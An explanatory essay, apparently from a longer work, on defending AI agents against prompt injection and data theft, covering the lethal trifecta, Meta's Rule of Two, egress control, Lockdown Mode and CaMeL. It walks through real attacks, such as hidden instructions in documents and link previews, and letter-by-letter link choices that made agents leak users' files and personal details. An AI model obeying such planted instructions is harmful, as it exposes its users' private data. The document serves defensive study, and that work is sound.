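Most of these measures take work that a prototype doesn't need. A broker can't add a password to an encrypted request without decrypting it, so the developer must either write a tool that makes the request outside the sandbox or have a proxy decrypt the traffic, which requires the sandbox to trust the proxy's certificate. Some programs ignore proxy settings and need further configuration.

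Isolation can also make a product less reliable and harder to monitor. Anthropic first ran the whole of Cowork's agent inside the virtual machine, so Cowork stopped working when the machine failed to start. Anthropic then moved the agent's main loop outside and kept only code execution inside, so Claude could still help the user fix the problem. It also moved some local tools outside because they needed to work with other programs on the computer. Companies' security teams complained that their software could not monitor activity inside the virtual machine. Anthropic lets them export logs afterwards, but admits that this isn't the same as live monitoring.

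Separation sometimes makes an agent faster or more convenient to use, as well as safer. When Anthropic moved the harness of Managed Agents out of the container that ran Claude's code, the median time to first token fell by roughly 60%, because sessions no longer had to wait for a container before the model could start. In Claude Code, the sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%, because the agent could work inside it without asking.

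The lost functions are harder to recover. The redesigned support assistant can't tell a customer whether other people have had the same fault, because it can't read their tickets. The company could add a function that returns the number of reports for each model of appliance, but Saltzer and Schroeder noted in 1975 that someone may be able to work out individual facts from statistics. If only one dishwasher of a certain model has been sold in a town, the number of reports for that model in that town shows whether the dishwasher's owner has reported a fault.

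Even well-chosen limits tend to loosen. People give an agent a new permission when a task fails without it, but they don't have the same reason to remove it later. Nudge found that when employees let an AI tool read their email or files, the access lasts until someone revokes it, often long after the employee has stopped using the tool. An agent may also keep its access when its creator changes jobs. In 2025, attackers stole tokens that companies had granted to Drift, a chat tool, and used them to take data from hundreds of companies' accounts with Salesforce, a customer database service.

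Saved approvals can spread secrets as well as permissions. When a developer tells Claude Code to run a command and not ask again, Claude Code saves the exact command, including any password, in a file. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners' secrets on GitHub* reports that the security company Apiiro found 104,185 public copies of this file on GitHub. They contained 2,539 secrets, found in about 2% of the projects that had published the file. Claude Code tries to keep the file out of shared code with a setting on the developer's computer, but that setting isn't copied with the project to another machine. Anthropic said it was looking into ways to prevent the leaks.

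Companies sometimes widen a model's access deliberately. Anthropic writes that a year earlier it would have rejected giving Claude enough access to take down one of Anthropic's internal services, but that it now grants such access routinely because it makes developers more productive. This may be sensible for each service, but the worst possible loss grows with every grant. A company that gives its agents more access as models improve may therefore suffer fewer attacks but larger losses.

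### When the job needs more than the rule allows

An assistant that manages someone's email has to read messages from strangers, search older mail for context and write replies. A stranger is allowed to send the owner a message but not to read any others, so under the rule, a session that contains the stranger's message shouldn't be able to open the rest of the mailbox. An assistant with that limit can't do its job, because it can't search older mail for context.

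The four measures help only a little here. A broker keeps the mailbox password from the attacker, but it will still forward private messages at the assistant's request. A five-minute token for one user still opens that user's whole mailbox, and forwarding three emails takes seconds. A tool that can reply only to people who have already written can still reply to an attacker who sent the first email. A sandbox has to contain the mail the assistant works on, so it doesn't keep that mail from a compromised assistant.

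*AI Agents Security* distinguishes between risk to the user and risk to the system. It compares an agent tricked into misusing one customer's account to a grandmother tricked into buying gift cards for a caller posing as her grandson. That is a problem for her but not for her bank, which would have a problem if one of its tellers were deceived. A reader replied that the user may be the teller, or someone in a personnel department, in which case the user's authority covers other people's data. For email, the distinction is weak whatever the user's job, because a mailbox contains what other people wrote in confidence to its owner.

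A developer can reduce the conflict by setting permissions separately for each request. If the owner asks what a colleague said about Thursday's meeting, the assistant can be given access to that colleague's recent messages and no ability to send anything. This fits Google's principle of matching permissions to the current request. It works less well when the owner asks the assistant to deal with everything that arrived overnight, because nobody knows in advance which older messages the assistant will need to write the replies. The assistant could write drafts for the owner to send, which prevents leaks through automatic replies, but the owner then has to check every draft.

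Anthropic leaves open whether an agent should have its own identity or inherit its user's permissions, but suspects the answer is a blend of the two. A separate identity would make the agent's actions visible in the logs and let the owner revoke its access without changing their own, but the assistant would still have to read the same amount of mail.

The owner needs an assistant that can use private messages without being able to pass them to the wrong person. Saltzer and Schroeder called a similar goal confinement, where a borrowed program may work with data but cannot release it. In 1975 they wrote that few systems tried to control information after handing it over, and that the methods for doing so were incomplete.

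## Separating untrusted text, private data and outgoing channels

An email assistant that reads strangers' messages, searches private mail and sends replies gives an attacker everything needed to steal that mail. The theft requires all three abilities. If no hostile text reaches the assistant, the attacker can't instruct it. If it can't open private mail, it can't expose any, and if it can't send anything out, the attacker receives nothing. A developer who needs all three abilities may still be able to keep them apart.

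### The lethal trifecta

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) named this combination and advised users to avoid it. It consists of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally that an attacker could use to steal data. Besides email, a tool that makes a web request, loads an image or shows the user a link to click can carry data out, as the image in EchoLeak did.

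Individually harmless tools can form the trifecta when combined. Many users connect tools from different makers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of attaching tools to language models. A single tool can also supply all three parts. GitHub's official MCP server could read issues that strangers had posted, access private projects and create pull requests, and researchers showed that an attacker could use it to extract private data. Willison notes that vendors have usually fixed such flaws in their own products by blocking the outgoing channel, but they can't do this for tools that users combine themselves.

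### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published that October, extends the idea beyond data theft. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta wants an agent to have at most two of these properties in one session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

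Changing state means altering something that lasts, such as a file, an order or a setting. An agent that needs all three properties shouldn't act on its own. A person has to approve what it does, or the developer needs another reliable way to check its actions.

The difference from the trifecta is easiest to see in symbols. Let U stand for untrusted text, P for private data, S for sensitive systems, X for external communication and W for the power to change state. The two warnings then apply when an agent has

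> Lethal trifecta: U and P and X.
>
> Rule of Two: U and (P or S) and (X or W).

Every agent with the trifecta therefore breaks the Rule of Two, but an agent can break the rule without having the trifecta. Suppose an agent reads suppliers' emails and can cancel orders in a company's stock system, but can't send anything out. A hostile email could make it cancel every order without any records leaving the company. This agent doesn't have the trifecta because it lacks X, but it breaks the Rule of Two through S and W. Willison agreed that the trifecta covered only data theft and welcomed the addition.

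Meta's main example is an email assistant, which can comply in three ways:

| Property removed | What the assistant may do | What the owner loses |
|---|---|---|
| A | Read mail only from trusted senders, such as close friends | Help with everyone else's messages |
| B | Work without sensitive data, for example in a test environment | Help with the real mailbox |
| C | Write only to trusted recipients, or send a draft after a person has checked it | Automatic replies to strangers |

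Removing C preserves most of what people want from such an assistant. Removing A is also less secure than it looks, because a close friend can forward a hostile message or lose control of their account.

The choice is easier for other products. Meta suggests that a research assistant could visit any website if its browser had no saved logins, which removes B. In October 2025, OpenAI offered a similar "logged out mode" in its Atlas browser that lets the agent use the web without the user's credentials. For a travel assistant that searches the web and holds the user's details, Meta would require confirmation of each booking and stop the agent from opening web addresses it had constructed itself.

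An agent can also change which two properties it has during a session. Meta gives the example of an agent that searches the internet first and then loses its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. Hostile text from the web is still in the context, but the agent can no longer send data out. The switch has to be permanent for that session, since an agent that regained its connection would have all three properties. If the agent could save notes for a later session that has a connection, those notes could carry the private data and the attacker's instructions into that session.

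### Whether two properties are safe

Meta's original diagram labelled every pair of properties "safe". Willison objected to that label for the pair of untrusted input and the ability to change state, because an agent with both can do harm even without access to private data. He added that making an exception for this pair would spoil the rule's simplicity.

Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers any sensitive system, not only private ones. An agent without B can change things only where a change can't seriously harm its user, such as in a tight sandbox. Meta also replaced "safe" with "lower risk" in the diagram.

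The reply answers the objection, but it makes the rule harder to apply. A developer can't tell whether an agent has B just by listing its databases, and must also judge whether an unwanted change would matter in each system the agent can alter. Access to a public forum might look harmless, but an attacker could use the agent to post fraudulent links there under a company's name. Meta says the rule doesn't cover the spread of spam, the agent's own mistakes, excessive privileges or false information in its answers. It calls the rule a supplement to least privilege, not a substitute.

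The properties also don't depend on whose data is involved. The redesigned support assistant reads a customer's ticket, opens that customer's record and can request a repair, so it has A, B and C. Meta's Rule of Two would require someone to supervise it, but the least-privilege rule allows it because the customer gains nothing by hijacking it. The Rule of Two is quicker to apply but will sometimes restrict an agent unnecessarily.

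For agents that need all three properties, the rule depends on the quality of the approval. Meta says that users may confirm a warning without reading it, as most testers in Anthropic's study did. It also expects human approval to fit poorly with background tasks, and is researching the use of other AI systems as supervisors. An AI supervisor could also miss attacks, so the agent's security would again depend on a model's success rate.

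### Egress control

Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, a collection of his notes, argues that the outgoing channel is generally the easiest part of the trifecta to restrict without making a product much less useful. Developers restrict it with egress control, a set of rules, enforced outside the model, on where a system may send data. In Claude Code's sandbox, for example, programs can reach the internet only through a proxy that runs outside the sandbox. The proxy checks each destination against a list of permitted domains and prompts the user about new ones.

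In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) compared such a list with instructions to the model in a study of link previews. When a user mentions a web address, many assistants automatically fetch the page and add its title, description and text to the context. An attacker can hide an instruction in the description, which the user may never see.

The researchers, who work at eBay, built a test agent on Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, and put a secret directly in its context. The user always asked the agent to summarize a page, which it reached either directly or through redirects. The page's title, description, body or link text contained an instruction to send the secret to the attacker's server, either whole or in four pieces. The researchers tested each of the 16 combinations 30 times, for a total of 480 runs.

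The agent contacted the attacker's server in 423 runs (88.1%) and never did so in 120 runs with harmless pages. In 95% of the successful attacks, the reply to the user looked normal, so a filter on replies would have missed them.

Asking for the secret in pieces made the attack less reliable but harder to spot. The agent contacted the server in 185 of 240 runs when asked to send the secret in pieces, and in 238 of 240 when asked to send it whole. The first request contained recognisable sensitive data in only 26% of the runs with pieces, compared with 97% of the runs with the whole secret. A run counted as a success if any request arrived, so the attacker may not have received the whole secret in some of the 185 runs.

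Lan and colleagues then tested defences against a single version of the attack, with 30 runs each:

| Defence | Agent tried to contact the attacker | Request got out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Instruction not to obey web content | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Tags marking the page as untrusted | 100% | 100% |
| Both the instruction and the tags | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| List of permitted domains | 100% | 0% |

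The last result follows almost entirely from the setup, since the attacker's domain was not on the list. It still shows the advantage of egress control, which let nothing out even though the model followed the attacker's instructions in all 30 runs.

The study also reports no leaks with several other network and content filters, but these results are less convincing. One filter looked for words such as "collect" in web addresses, which an attacker could easily avoid. Another looked for random-looking text, and the agent attempted no leaks while it was on. A filter that checks finished requests should not change how often a model attempts them, so something else probably affected that test.

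The 88% comes from a small model tested under conditions that favoured the attacker, so it is not an estimate for current products. Lan and colleagues suggest that stronger models might be more vulnerable because they follow instructions and use tools more reliably. The tests of 2026 models suggest the opposite, at least for models trained to resist injection.

### Lockdown Mode

OpenAI offers ChatGPT users a setting called Lockdown Mode that restricts outgoing channels. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it for organisations in February, and OpenAI began extending it to personal accounts in June. The company first said it was for a small group, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations, and that most users didn't need it.

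With Lockdown Mode on, ChatGPT can read only stored copies of web pages. Reading a stored copy sends no request to the site, so stolen data can't leave OpenAI's network in a web address. Relying on stored copies also means that search results may be old or missing.

OpenAI's help page, *Lockdown Mode*, lists the setting's other restrictions. ChatGPT can't display images in ordinary replies, which closes the kind of route that EchoLeak used. The setting also turns off agent mode and Deep Research, the target of ShadowLeak. Code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editing space, can't use the network, and ChatGPT can't download files for analysis. Users can still upload files and generate images. On personal accounts, the mode also blocks live access to outside services and any app actions that conflict with its protections.

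Lockdown Mode leaves organisations more room for error because it does not switch off every app for their employees. Some of their work depends on apps, so administrators choose which ones to allow. OpenAI advises them to consider who can see the result of each action. Reading from a trusted app creates nothing an attacker could see, although it may bring sensitive data into the context. Writing is riskier, and OpenAI recommends against any write action whose result an attacker might see, such as a comment on a public GitHub project.

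The mode doesn't remove hostile text, so an instruction in an uploaded file or a stored web page can still make ChatGPT give a wrong answer. OpenAI also doesn't guarantee that the mode prevents every leak, since an enabled app, an unforeseen combination of features or a new technique might still let data out. Users can turn the mode off for a single chat, and it doesn't affect Codex's network access, which has its own settings.

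Willison welcomed Lockdown Mode because its limits don't rely on an AI system that an attacker could also deceive. He also concluded that ChatGPT's default settings do not robustly protect against a determined data thief.

### Approved destinations that carry data out

Egress control works only if the permitted destinations can't pass data to an attacker. Three cases from 2026 show how that assumption can fail.

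In January, two days after Claude Cowork launched, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* demonstrated that an attacker could get a user's files uploaded to the attacker's Anthropic account through Anthropic's servers, which Cowork was permitted to contact. The instructions were in a Word document, in tiny white text, and no step required approval. Rehberger had already reported the weakness in Anthropic's chat service, and Anthropic had acknowledged it but not fixed it. The faulty assumption was that data sent to Anthropic would stay with the user. Anthropic put a new check on session tokens inside Cowork's virtual machine, because its servers couldn't distinguish Cowork's requests from any other customer's.

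**Copilot Cowork, May.** Microsoft's agent asks for approval before it sends a message, unless the recipient is its own user. Its designers had assumed that such a message would reach no one else. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* describes how hidden instructions made the agent send its user a Teams message containing outside images. The image addresses included links that let anyone download the user's files, and the attacker received these links when the user opened the message. The attack worked in all five trials. PromptArmor's workaround is for administrators to block file downloads, which also stops people from printing the files or opening them in Word. Blocking outside images in the agent's messages would close this route with less disruption.

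**Claude's web-fetch tool, July.** Claude's chat service can hold memories of a user's past conversations. To protect them, Anthropic let the tool open only addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned, so that Claude couldn't write private data into a new address. *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets* (Willison, 2026) reports Ayush Paul's discovery that the tool also followed links on pages it had already fetched. Paul used a site with a separate link for each letter to get Claude to spell out the user's name, home city and employer. The restriction failed because Claude could reveal data through its choice of links, without writing any of the addresses itself. Anthropic fixed the flaw by no longer letting the tool follow links on fetched pages.

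The web-fetch attack also leaks data through the model's choices. Each choice among 26 links can carry log₂ 26, or about 4.7 bits, so eight choices can carry nearly 38 bits, more than enough to encode a nine-digit number. Search results still let the model choose among addresses, and an attacker who owned several of them could in principle learn something from which one the model opened. That channel is much narrower, because the attacker would have to get each page into the results.

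Lists of approved sites can also contain mistakes. According to Willison's notes on the Antigravity attack, Google's default list included a public service that lets anyone record incoming web requests. Salesforce's list for its agent included an expired domain, which security researchers registered and received customer data through. To check a destination, a developer therefore has to know what it does with a request, who controls it and who can read the result.

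### Tracking where data came from

An egress rule based on destination treats all data sent to the same address alike. A mailbox owner may want the assistant to send a colleague the date of a meeting but not last year's medical letters. To allow one and block the other, the software must track where each piece of data came from.

One approach is taint tracking, an older method from software security. Lan and colleagues propose marking everything from a web page as tainted when it enters the system. Any tool input that the page influenced would inherit the mark, and the harness could then block the call, log it or ask the user. This would flag a secret even if the agent sent it in four harmless-looking pieces, which a filter that searches for passwords would miss.

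Tracking untrusted text through a language model is hard because, once the model has read any, a cautious tracker would have to mark everything the model writes afterwards as tainted. An assistant could then do almost nothing after opening its first email.

CaMeL, from Google DeepMind's paper *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, avoids this problem by dividing the work between two models. One plans the task without seeing any untrusted text, and the other reads that text but has no access to tools. Ordinary software connects them and tracks the data. Willison welcomed the design as a promising new direction after seeing "alarmingly little progress towards a robust solution" for two and a half years.

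Suppose the owner of a mailbox asks the assistant to find the invoice number in Priya's latest email and send it to the accounts department. In a design like CaMeL, the request would go through these steps:

1. The planning model receives the owner's request and the descriptions of the tools. It writes a short program that fetches Priya's latest email, extracts the invoice number, looks up the accounts department in the owner's contacts and sends the number there.
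2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, starts to run the program. It fetches the email but doesn't show it to the planning model.
3. The reading model receives the email and a question about the invoice number. It can return an answer but can't call any tools.
4. The interpreter records that the answer came from Priya's email and that the address came from the owner's contacts.
5. Before it sends anything, the interpreter checks the origin of each input against a policy. The policy might accept a recipient only from the owner's request or contacts, and the owner might have to approve any other.

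Suppose Priya's email contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole mailbox to an outsider. The instruction may completely control the reading model's output, but that model has no tool for searching or sending mail. The program contains no step that forwards the mailbox, and the planning model can't add one because it never receives the instruction. At worst, the reading model returns something other than the invoice number, and that text goes to the accounts department.

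In the notation of the threat model, an attacker could choose any output and the harness would act on it. Here the actions come from a program π(u), which the planning model writes from the owner's request u alone. The hostile text can change only v, the values that the reading model returns. The worst case is therefore

> the maximum of H(E(π(u), v)) over all values v that pass the policy.

This limit holds even if the attacker controls the reading model completely, but it depends on the interpreter and the policy being correct and on u being trustworthy. It would not have helped the Anthropic employee who pasted a colleague's malicious prompt into Claude Code, because the employee had submitted that prompt as the request.

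The program may also contain branches. If the owner asks the assistant to forward a message only when it is urgent, a stranger can get a message forwarded by claiming it is urgent. The attacker can choose between the actions in the program but can't add new ones. These choices can also reveal information to someone who can observe them, and explicit secrecy doesn't rule out this leak either.

Developers can use the same division of labour less formally. Anthropic notes that an agent can give untrusted material to a sub-agent, which returns structured facts in place of the original text. It also warns that the main agent may trust the sub-agent's report more than it would trust a web page, which can give an attacker's text in that report more authority. CaMeL's interpreter avoids this by checking where the data originally came from, regardless of which model handled it last.

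### What data tracking leaves open

A system that controls every tool call can still give its owner false information. If the owner asks for a summary of a stranger's email, the reading model has to write it from the stranger's text, so the attacker may be able to make the model omit a warning or invent a deadline. The interpreter can label the summary as coming from the email, but it can't check whether the summary is accurate. An owner who believes the summary could pay a false bill by hand without the assistant making any forbidden call.

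The origin of data is also a poor guide to whether an action is safe when the action is supposed to depend on untrusted data. For example, a new supplier's bank details normally come from the supplier's invoice. A policy based only on origin would either block all payments to account numbers from emailed invoices or allow them all, whether genuine or fraudulent. The software can ask the owner to decide, but then safety depends on whether the owner checks the number against a source other than the invoice.

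Separating planning from reading also rules out some tasks. The separation gives its full benefit only if the planning model can set out the steps before any model reads the untrusted text. That is possible for a request to send one number to one department, but not for a request to follow a setup guide from a website, because the guide contains the steps. A similar problem arises when a coding agent runs a test, reads the error message and chooses what to try next, since the message may contain text that an outsider wrote. A developer can let the planning model read such text, but an attacker can then influence the plan again.

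People who assemble an agent from other companies' tools also can't use these designs, because they can't add an interpreter to a chat application or make each tool report the origin of its data. Willison thinks their only safe option is to avoid the trifecta.

A request to deal with everything that arrived overnight falls between the two kinds of task. The planning model can't know what the senders will ask for, but it can write a program that handles each message separately. The reading model could give each message one of a few fixed labels and draft a reply using only that message. The program could file the messages by label and leave the drafts for the owner to send. An attacker could then get a message misfiled or a misleading draft written, but couldn't search the rest of the mailbox. If a reply depends on older mail, the owner would still have to write it or make a separate request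 that names the mail the assistant may use.
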